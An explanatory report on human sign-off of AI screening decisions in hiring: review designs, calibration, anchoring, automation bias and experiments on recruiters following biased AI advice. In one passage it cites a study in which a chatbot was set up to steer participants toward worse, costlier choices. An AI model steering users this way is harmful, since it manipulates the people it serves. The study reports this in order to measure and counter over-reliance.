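# Human sign-off on AI decisions in hiring, and when delegation gives an AI system more agency

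## What is a human sign-off, and where does it come in hiring?

A human sign-off is a step at which a named person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. In hiring, the output is usually a score, a ranking or a proposed rejection, and the person is a recruiter or the manager filling the vacancy. The employer is the system's deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it, and a separate vendor has usually built it. Reviewers override the system when they depart from its recommendation, and rubber-stamp its output when they approve it without considering whether it is right.

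### The five stages of hiring

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. In late 2025 they interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text), then catalogued the features of the hiring software those recruiters mentioned. They found AI features at every stage except the offer.

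In job design, the employer decides what the work is and what it requires. Recruiters now use AI to write the job description, and often the interview questions and the marking rubric as well. The person who later signs off on a candidate may therefore be applying criteria that nobody chose. One recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-written rubric without checking it. The team missed that the seventh item, partway down the list, did not belong there.

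The next stage is sourcing, in which the employer advertises the post or looks for candidates. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of suggested candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that these recruiters view about 106 CVs per job on average and contact about 23 people. The people they don't contact never applied, so there is no record of a rejection.

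Most sign-offs happen at screening, where the employer compares applications with the requirements of the job. At the interview stage, AI tools transcribe, summarise and score, and some conduct the interview. *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports a survey of 2,950 active job seekers by the hiring software company Greenhouse. One recruiter in the New York study puts AI summaries of his interviews in the file for the hiring manager, along with the full transcripts, which he said people very rarely open.

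People still choose who gets an offer, so an employer can truthfully say that people make all its final hiring decisions. This does little to help applicants who were rejected earlier, at screening.

### What screening tools do

The simplest tools apply a fixed rule. The employer asks a yes-or-no question at the start, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and the software removes everyone who gives the wrong answer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, often found these "kill questions" when it examined automated recruitment. It collected evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Carter (2026) in *Recruitment Rewired*. The ICO's *Key findings* treat kill questions separately because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate applicants.

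Scoring tools evaluate applicants, and the employers in the ICO's study used them on CVs, written answers, interview transcripts, psychometric tests and games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) describes a system from the vendor pymetrics in which applicants play 12 or 16 games and a model built for the position turns the record of their play into a score between 0 and 1.

A ranking tool orders applicants by score. Jobindex's system, for example, compares the text of the job advertisement with that of each CV, predicts how well they match, and lists the top candidates. With ranking, an applicant's chances depend on who else applied, which is not the case with a fixed pass mark.

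People often call both rule-based systems and learned models "AI". The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British body for employers of graduates and apprentices, distinguishes the two in its survey *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). It defines automation as preset rules or benchmarks, and AI as systems that learn from data to rank or filter more complex information. Employers reported full automation for 57% of numerical reasoning tests. AI-only systems were much less common, at 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for other psychometric tests. People ran nearly all in-person interviews.

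AI agents go a step further by carrying out tasks of many steps themselves, including actions such as messaging or rejecting candidates. A senior recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues used one to screen CVs. She said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% that it approved on to an interview, because she knew they had passed the bot's screening. She still felt in control, since she was the responsible person and the bot did only what she told it to do. Her case shows that a recruiter can feel in charge of a selection that she hardly looks at, though a study of 22 volunteers can't show how common this is.

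### One post, 1,000 applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for one post. A tool scores them all, the employer has time to interview 50, and a recruiter confirms the list. Four separate things happen between the application and the reply:

- **Output:** the tool gives each applicant a number, say 0.62.
- **Recommendation:** a cut-off turns the numbers into a proposal, which is to interview the top 50 and reject the rest.
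- **Decision:** the employer settles who goes forward.
- **Execution:** the software updates 1,000 records and sends the invitations and the rejection emails.

Different organisations can be responsible for different steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the process for 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings, all assessed with one vendor's tool. The vendor's models made a prediction about each applicant, and the employer received a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend". The employer, not the vendor, then decided whether to reject the applicant.

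Employers don't have to keep the four steps separate, though. The recruiter's screen might show 50 names and a button marked "confirm". With one click, she accepts the scores as a fair measure, adopts the cut-off, makes the decision and sends 1,000 emails. The log will record her name and the time, but not which of the four steps she thought about.

Nor does the list of 50 show her most of what she is deciding. By confirming it she also rejects 950 people, and those rejections are decisions just as much as the invitations are. Rejection is the usual outcome in hiring. According to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025), 155 large British employers took on about 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, or fewer than two for every hundred. (A thousand applicants for a single post is on the high side: Prospects Luminate,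 a British source on the graduate labour market, puts the average graduate vacancy at 140. But the ICO describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 places.)

If the tool has overrated someone among the 50, the interviewer has a good chance of noticing, but the employer never meets the other 950 and so won't find out if the tool has underrated one of them. The sign-off is the last chance to catch an underrated applicant, and the reviewer can do so only by opening files that the tool has marked as not worth opening. Reading all 950 at two minutes each would take about 32 hours.

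### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and regulators often describe human oversight by the person's position relative to the system's "loop", its repeated cycle of taking in information and acting on it. Kaya and Bogers describe three positions, taken from earlier work by Methnani and colleagues. A person in the loop takes part in every decision cycle. A person on the loop supervises while the system runs and steps in only when needed. When the person is out of the loop, the system operates alone. Collision detection works this way because a human would react too slowly.

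In the example, the recruiter is in the loop if no email goes out until she confirms the list. She is on the loop if the software sends rejections as applications arrive, but she can watch a dashboard and stop the software. She is out of the loop if the software sends the emails based on the scores alone. A sign-off, by definition, puts a person in the loop.

The term "in the loop" describes a recruiter's position in the hiring process, not how much attention she pays. It applies to the Jobindex recruiters, who assess the suggested candidates, run their own searches and choose whom to contact, but also to a recruiter who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds.

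This is worrying because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss evidence against it. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how this can happen in routine hiring. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can also read every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. A red candidate with a strong answer that the tool had misjudged would be rejected too, even though the manager could have read the answer.

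The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions under British law because they were taken without meaningful human involvement. The manager may well have properly reviewed the greens in the same batch, so the claim that "a human reviewed it" can be true for one applicant and false for another applying for the same job. The ICO doesn't say why the manager rubber-stamped the rejections. The manager could have trusted the colours too much or had too little time, and a rejected candidate couldn't tell which.

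### How common is AI screening?

The best recent survey is *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) staff, polled its research panel in December 2025. It found that 39% of HR professionals said their department used AI, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in HR. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, but it polled people likely to know and separated recruiting from other uses. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, a peer-reviewed study of New Jersey employers by Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), likewise found that AI use "remains modest" at each phase of hiring, and that employers use it more for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones. Large employers are more likely to use AI and presumably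 receive more applications, so the share of applicants screened by AI is probably higher than the share of employers that screen with it.

The polls on automatic rejection are weaker, and their results vary widely. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells a CV builder. Only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19% said it screened some out using rules set by people. But MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 65% of employers said AI rejects applicants before any human review. In Britain, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment staff by the background-checking firm Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

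Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. "AI automatically rejects candidates" can include automatic rejection based on a question about work permits, while "limited human review" suggests something more drastic. Mike Bradshaw of the HR software firm Pinpoint told SHRM that rejection emails triggered by basic criteria are widespread, but that AI making nuanced hiring decisions alone is still the exception. This supports the lower figures for rejection based on an AI's judgement. But 6% is likely too low, because it includes only managers who know and admit that review is limited. Although most employers in the ICO's study believed their tools only supported human decisions, the regulator saw evidence that the tools were making those decisions in practice.

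It is therefore an open question whether the recruiter with 1,000 applicants changes anything by approving the tool's recommendations. She would have to notice a bad recommendation, reverse it, and choose better than the tool did. A second question is how removing her approval and letting the system act alone would affect the applicants, whoever must answer for the result, and how much agency the system has.

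## How can an approval step be designed?

The design of the approval step partly determines whether the recruiter with 1,000 applicants changes anything. Her employer has to decide which cases reach her and what happens to a case if she does nothing. Smaller choices include whether she sees the score before she reads the application.

### Six forms of review

Employers can arrange review in at least six ways, and only some of them make every decision wait for a person.

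The strictest design requires a recruiter to approve every case. The tool scores an application, and the software sends the applicant nothing until the recruiter has opened the application and confirmed or changed the result. In principle she can catch any mistake that shows in the file, but some mistakes don't show in any single file. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three language models rated the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. The other two models showed similar patterns. If a hiring tool behaves like this, a recruiter reading one rejected application can't tell that the applicant might have passed from a different place in the queue. She will also miss a bad criterion, such as the stray rubric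 item that one recruitment team overlooked, if she applies it herself.

Another option is to require human approval only for rejections. The tool advances applicants by itself, but the employer rejects nobody until a recruiter approves. This directs the recruiter's attention to applicants who would otherwise not get an interview. However, she doesn't check applicants the tool overrates, who may take interview places from better ones. This option also saves very little work when 950 of 1,000 outcomes are rejections. It would reverse a common practice, since the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

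With a veto period, the software displays a proposed decision and carries it out after, say, 48 hours unless somebody objects. The recruiter is on the loop, and her silence counts as consent. If nobody reviews a decision in time, any mistake in it goes through. The lack of an objection also doesn't show whether the recruiter read the decision carefully and agreed or was on holiday.

Under escalation, the tool decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. If she does nothing, the uncertain cases wait and the rest go ahead. She never sees the cases that the tool gets wrong but doesn't flag as uncertain.

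An employer can also let the tool's decisions stand and audit a random sample. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* (2026) allow something close to this for shortlisting, where the selection panel either moderates the tool's results or reviews a random sample large enough to show that its results agree with the panel's. If nobody does the audit, every decision stands and nobody learns the error rate. An audit also helps only the applicants in the sample. A small one will probably reveal that a tool makes many mistakes, but it can easily miss rare ones. If 10 of the 950 rejections are wrong, a random sample of 50 rejections will miss them all about 58% of the time. If 47 are wrong, it will miss them all only about 7% of the time. For new tools, the Australian Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted recruitment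 tools* suggests running them alongside the old ones for a while, which would reveal many more of the disagreements.

Finally, there is review on appeal, in which a person looks at a rejection only if the applicant objects. The software company GitLab uses this design, according to its *Recruitment Privacy Policy*. It automatically rejects applicants whose answers about visas, work permits or location rule them out, and anyone who objects can ask a trained recruitment specialist for a separate review and an explanation. This is reasonable for questions of fact, where applicants can usually tell that something has gone wrong. It is much weaker for scores, because an applicant has no way of knowing that 0.70 would have been a fairer score than the model's 0.31.

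### Fifty hours or 100 minutes

Reading 1,000 applications takes 50 hours at three minutes each, which is more than a working week, or 100 minutes at six seconds each. An AI tool would screen them in about 17 minutes, based on the speed of about one CV per second reported in deployment studies cited in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

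If an employer gives the recruiter one eight-hour day, she therefore has 29 seconds per application, whatever her instructions are. The table shows the reading time under each form of review at three minutes per file. The numbers of escalated cases, audited files and appeals are made up for illustration.

| Form of review | Files read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 50 |
| Rejections only | 950 | 47.5 |
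| Veto period | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 50 |
| Escalation of 200 uncertain cases | 200 | 10 |
| Random audit of 50 rejections | 50 | 2.5 |
| Appeals from 20 applicants | 20 | 1 |

If the recruiter has only 100 minutes, she can glance at all 1,000 files or read 33 of them properly. The employer would learn more about whether the tool works if she read 33 files chosen at random, even though a log of 1,000 human approvals looks better.

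### Escalation by confidence score

Escalation looks like the efficient compromise because the recruiter spends her ten hours on decisions where the tool's confidence is low. Escalation depends on how well the score indicates the tool's chance of being right. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten applicants who get 0.9 are suitable.

Suppose the tool advances everyone above 0.8, rejects everyone below 0.2, and sends the rest to a person. If its scores are badly calibrated, perhaps only seven in ten candidates who score 0.9 are suitable, and the other three advance without human review. The employer can correct this by adjusting the scores if it has reliable data on who was suitable.

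Calibration describes averages, though, so a well-calibrated tool can still be badly wrong about a particular person. For example, a former army logistics officer might apply to manage a warehouse and score 0.05 because the tool was trained on few military CVs. Most people with that score are unsuitable, so the tool is still well calibrated, but the software rejects her without escalating the case. Widening the band for human review would help only if it included scores as low as hers, and then the recruiter would be reading nearly every application again.

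Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, measured how unreliable confidence scores can be for deciding which answers to release without human review. One model answered 8,495 questions about financial reports, a stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the first model revised it over ten rounds. The aim was to keep errors among the released answers below 5%. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores that met a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring perfect scores in all of those rounds eliminated the errors but left at least 98.7% of the questions to people.

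Cho and Sun's method first checks a pilot batch of answers, then picks the rule that automates the most work among those shown to stay under the error limit. They used the known correctness of the answers in place of experts' judgements. With 5,000 checked answers, the method automated 24% of the questions on average, with an error rate of 1.2%. With 1,000 checked answers, it sent every question to a person in 27 of 30 trials.

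They also proved that running the AI more often can't replace these human checks. The number of checks needed grows as the inverse square of the safety margin, the gap between the tool's true error rate and the allowed limit. Showing that errors are below 5% takes roughly four times as many checked cases for a tool with a true error rate of 4% as for one at 3%, because the margin is half as wide.

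Few employers could assemble 5,000 checks for one kind of job, and their checks would be less useful than checks of financial answers, which are right or wrong. A hiring panel can say whether it agrees with a rejection, but not whether the rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

Combining the recruiter's estimate with the tool's may not avoid the problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several parties' probability estimates into a yes or a no. It proves that a rule that never does worse than the least accurate party, in any possible situation, must essentially always follow the same party. This requirement is strict, and a combined rule that fails it can still do well in a particular workplace, but the employer has to measure how its own recruiters and tool perform there.

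Breast screening offers the best evidence of escalation by score in real use. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden in which software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers for everyone (6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women screened), with 44% less reading work. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups at the interim analysis of 80,033 women. Escalation can therefore work well, but in MASAI a radiologist still looked at the images of women with the lowest scores, whereas many low-scoring job applicants get no human review.

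An older Norwegian analysis, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, estimated the effect of leaving low-scoring images unread. Dropping scores of 1 to 5 out of 10 would have removed 54% of the examinations in its sample and missed only 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found. But the dropped examinations would also have included those for 74 of 305 interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

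Radiologists had also missed those 74, so keeping a human reader wouldn't necessarily have saved anyone. But a clinic that tested the cut-off only against cancers its radiologists had found would have thought the cut-off nearly harmless. An employer makes the same mistake when it tests a hiring tool against its recruiters' past choices. A newer model doesn't necessarily help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

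### Judging before or after seeing the score

A recruiter who sees a score of 0.31 before opening an application may read the application looking for reasons for that score. Psychologists call the pull of an initial number anchoring, and *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether it matters when people see the number. Participants read background information and then estimated a quantity, with an anchor number shown either before or after the reading. On average, their estimates got 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came second. The test didn't involve AI advice, but it supports hiding the score until the recruiter has formed a view.

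The closest experiment with AI advice, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), used older tools. Some radiologists recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They agreed with the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, so judging first made them more independent but no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. Whether judging first improves decisions depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the tool.

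The radiologists who judged first took no longer over their cases. The same may not hold in hiring, because a radiologist has to look at the image anyway, whereas a recruiter with a list of scores can skip the CV.

Some evidence from sourcing supports the reverse order. Kaya and Bogers found that Jobindex recruiters produced the fairest lists by gender when they looked at the recommended candidates before searching for more themselves. But the recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, so those jobs may have differed from the others. A fair gender balance also doesn't show that the recruiters caught the tool's mistakes.

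### Cognitive forcing and explanations

Judging first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Other versions delay the AI's explanation or ask the reviewer why the AI might be wrong.

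In an early experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, pointed out that forcing had also made people reject good advice, so they performed no better than people working without AI.

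Vasconcelos and colleagues model reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit, with forcing as a way of changing the effort. On this view, an explanation should help when it makes the recommendation easier to check. A recruiter can check "No forklift licence listed" against the CV in seconds, but "Low predicted fit" gives her nothing to check and may only make the score sound more authoritative.

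Explanations can also undo the benefit of having people decide first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants made a choice, and the AI then explained why its own choice was better. They over-relied on the AI about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation without deciding first, probably because an argument aimed at someone's own answer is more persuasive.

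*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, an April 2026 review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, and notes that studies have often found explanations to cause over-reliance. The newest experiments are less encouraging about forcing. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards certain choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A short warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result with no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't show that writing does harm. But employers have a reason to test a compulsory comment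 box before relying on one.

The same paper cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. Changing what the AI displays has worked better in that setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a 2022 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. The equivalent in hiring would be to show the recruiter "two years' experience, advert asks for three" instead of "reject". The experiment did not test CV screening, but the change is easy to try.

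### Authority, second opinions and planted mistakes

None of this helps if the recruiter can't act on what she notices. According to the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, she needs the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and the training and qualifications to disagree with the tool. An employer can undermine all of these without changing the policy, for example by asking her to justify every override to her manager while never questioning an approval.

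If the software requires a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI's recommendation, agreeing is quicker, so she has an incentive to agree. Requiring a reason for either decision removes that incentive, though it takes longer. The reason should also refer to the application, since "low score" only repeats the recommendation.

A second reviewer doubles the reading time, to 100 hours for the 1,000 applicants. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they accepted bad advice from the AI less often but also rejected good advice more often. The effect was the same whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes accepted bad advice less often without rejecting more good advice. This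 favours letting recruiters consult a colleague when they are in doubt, rather than sending every file to two people, at least for recruiters who do have doubts.

The employer also needs to find out whether its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking. One is to use a checklist that covers whether the reviewer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. The other is to watch reviewers at work and count how often they spot and correct bad outputs. An employer could do the second by planting test cases, such as a strong fictional application that the tool appears to have marked for rejection. If a recruiter approves eight out of ten of these rejections, her approval of real decisions is little evidence that they were right. But planted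 cases test only the kinds of mistake that the employer has thought of, and a recruiter who learns to recognise them will pass without reading the real applications any better.

### Four written policies

The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* guidance is the most demanding of four published policies. It allows staff to use AI to summarise CVs and compare them with the job description, but never as the basis for eliminating a candidate. Staff must check the summaries against the original applications and record a human rationale for screening decisions. Taken literally, these rules require somebody to read all 1,000 applications.

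The Australian Public Service Commission asks for less reading. Its rule that AI "must not make the final decision" leaves responsibility with the selection panel and the official who approves the panel's choice. But the panel may check shortlisting by random sample, so shortlisting could be the final decision for most rejected applicants, with no one reading their applications.

In *Using AI in the interview process*, GitLab tells candidates that it doesn't use AI to make decisions in hiring and that people always make the hiring decisions. Under its privacy policy, described above, software rejects some applicants before anyone reads their applications. The two statements are compatible if a fixed rule about work permits isn't AI and an early rejection isn't a "hiring decision", but a rejected applicant might not read them that way.

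The Canadian government's guide *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process* instead allows managers to use AI to rank or score candidates only if they can explain the tool's criteria, its assessment of each candidate, and how they used the result. This would rule out many opaque scoring tools, regardless of who reviews the output. But a manager could still explain the tool without opening most of the applications, and neither this guide nor the other three policies sets a minimum review time per application.

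## Do reviewers notice and reverse bad recommendations?

An employer can't tell from a written policy whether its recruiters ever stop a bad recommendation. The software records every approval and override, so the employer knows how often recruiters agree with the tool, but not why. A recruiter who approves 95% of its recommendations may be deferring to it, or may have read each application and reached the same conclusion independently.

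High agreement is also easy to reach when most applicants are rejected. If a tool and a recruiter who never sees its output each reject 95% of applicants at random, they will agree on about 90% of applicants.

### Agreement and influence

A better measure is influence, which is how much a reviewer's choice about the same candidate changes depending on whether the AI recommends them.

Suppose two recruiters, Ana and Ben, review the same 100 applicants, of whom the tool recommends 50. Each agrees with the tool on 80 applicants. Ana ignores the recommendations and happens to reach the same decision in those 80 cases. Ben finds 60 applicants hard to judge and follows the tool on all of them. He decides the other 40 himself and agrees with the tool on 20.

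Now reverse all 100 recommendations, and suppose that Ana and Ben review everyone afresh.

| Recruiter | Agrees at first | Agrees after the reversal | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The tool has no influence on Ana and a 60-percentage-point influence on Ben. The employer can't see this difference in its log, which contains only the first column of numbers. It could measure the difference by reversing recommendations on copies of old applications, but it shouldn't reverse them for real applicants. Researchers usually assign people at random to see different recommendations and compare the groups' average choices.

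The tool's large influence isn't necessarily bad, because Ben is right to follow the tool if it is more accurate than he is. Whether overrides help is a separate question. But if the tool makes a mistake about one of his 60 hard cases, his sign-off won't stop it.

### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much biased recommendations change people's choices. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,526 choices by 528 of them. For each choice, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview.

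Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural societies, and used work histories that other people had rated as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In the remaining trials, participants had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often the majority was white.

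Each participant did this once without AI, and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, which in the severely biased condition recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. For the moderate bias, they measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates, and used those rates either unchanged or reversed to favour the other group.

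The table shows how often participants picked a white majority. The high-status jobs were well-paid ones such as construction manager, and the low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
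| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, switching which group they favoured shifted participants' choices by 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 points for low-status jobs. When the bias was moderate, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did.

Reviewers followed severely biased advice slightly less closely. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that even if people can recognise the bias, their awareness isn't strong enough to cancel it. That may be right, but when an AI recommends one group every time, even careless or random departures from its advice look like resistance.

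There is better evidence that doubting the AI isn't enough to stop reviewers from following it. In Wilson and colleagues' study, even participants who said the recommendations were poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI's severe bias matched a common stereotype, but changed them a lot when it went against one. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers present them as leads for further work.

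The experiment also included an implicit association test, in which people quickly sort words and pictures. Sorting some pairs faster suggests an unconscious association, here between race and social status. Taking the test before choosing candidates, rather than afterwards, raised the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by about 13%.

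The University of Washington reports this as a 13% drop in bias, which is too confident. The order of the tasks had a significantly different effect for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The result also doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. An employer might reasonably try the test, but shouldn't count on it to protect applicants.

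The participants weren't HR professionals. Hiring experience made no detectable difference among them, but few recruiters would treat a pretend task like a real vacancy. More importantly, the candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without accepting a worse one. Using a recommendation to break a tie is sensible if you have no reason to suspect it. Each participant also saw severely biased advice only once, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on an AI's bias without preferring either group themselves, but not that they would approve a clearly worse applicant.

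### When one candidate is better

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested this with 694 French professionals who screen job applications. The participants read an advert for an HR manager and compared two CVs, one of which fitted the advert better. A control group saw no recommendation. The others saw one that favoured either the better or the worse candidate and came from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional company's matching software.

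Participants later reported trusting the human expert more than the software, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, but the software changed their choices more. Without advice, about 36% ranked the worse candidate first. This rose to 55% after bad advice from the software and to 40% after bad advice from the human expert, though the latter increase was too small to be significant.

Participants trusted the software's bad advice almost as much as its good advice, so many of them probably didn't notice when it was bad. Good advice didn't significantly widen the gap between the scores they gave the two candidates, so in this experiment the harm from bad advice was greater than the benefit from good advice.

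The published averages also imply that about two-thirds of the recruiters chose the better candidate when the software recommended that person, compared with 45% when it recommended the other. The software's recommendation therefore changed the share choosing the better candidate by roughly 20 percentage points or a little more, compared with about 14 points for the human expert's.

The recruiters who felt most superior to the software were more likely to follow its bad advice. More experienced recruiters were also more likely to follow it, though the evidence for this was weaker. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that experience of ordinary recruitment doesn't teach people how such software fails, and only 5% of their sample used it regularly. They also suggest that recruiters assumed the software had detected something in the CV that they had missed, which can be a reasonable assumption.

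The control group's choices show that the two CVs also weren't very different, so calling the advice "bad" depends partly on accepting the researchers' view of the candidates. But the gap between trust and behaviour appeared again in a later experiment with 746 professionals, who complied more with an algorithm than with human advice while still reporting more trust in human experts (Lacroux and Martin Lacroux, 2023, *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations*). So an employer whose recruiters say they are sceptical of AI still knows little about whether they follow its advice.

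### Better tools and less effort

As a hiring tool gets more accurate, recruiters have less reason to check its advice for mistakes. Dell'Acqua describes this problem with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application takes effort, which reduces her reward by C. If she checks, she always finds the right answer and ends up with 1 − C. If she doesn't, she follows the tool's advice, and her expected reward is the probability that it is right.

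She therefore checks only when the tool's signal puts the applicant's chance of being suitable between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, she checks an applicant with a 60% chance and accepts one with a 90% chance without checking, even though one in ten applicants with a 90% chance is unsuitable. A more precise tool puts more applicants near 0% or 100%, so she checks fewer applicants overall.

In the model, the reviewer checks every candidate if the tool is useless and none if it is perfect, and she makes no mistakes in either case. She does make some with a tool in between, so improving a poor tool can make the final decisions worse, at least for a while. The model exaggerates this effect by assuming that checking always reveals the truth, but Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension remains without that assumption.

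To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance website at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to judge the applicants only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which applicants were good enough.

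The recruiters had either no tool or one that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and the instructions gave its accuracy. They got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below come from the other 32 and cover only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| Tool | Followed the tool | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20 | 72% |
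| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

In the experiment's clearest result, recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. Recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool, so the difference came from the weaker tool slowing people down. The result therefore doesn't quite show that good AI makes people lazy.

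The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weaker. The difference between 75% and 74% correct could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua found a larger difference when he also accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision, but it was borderline significant.

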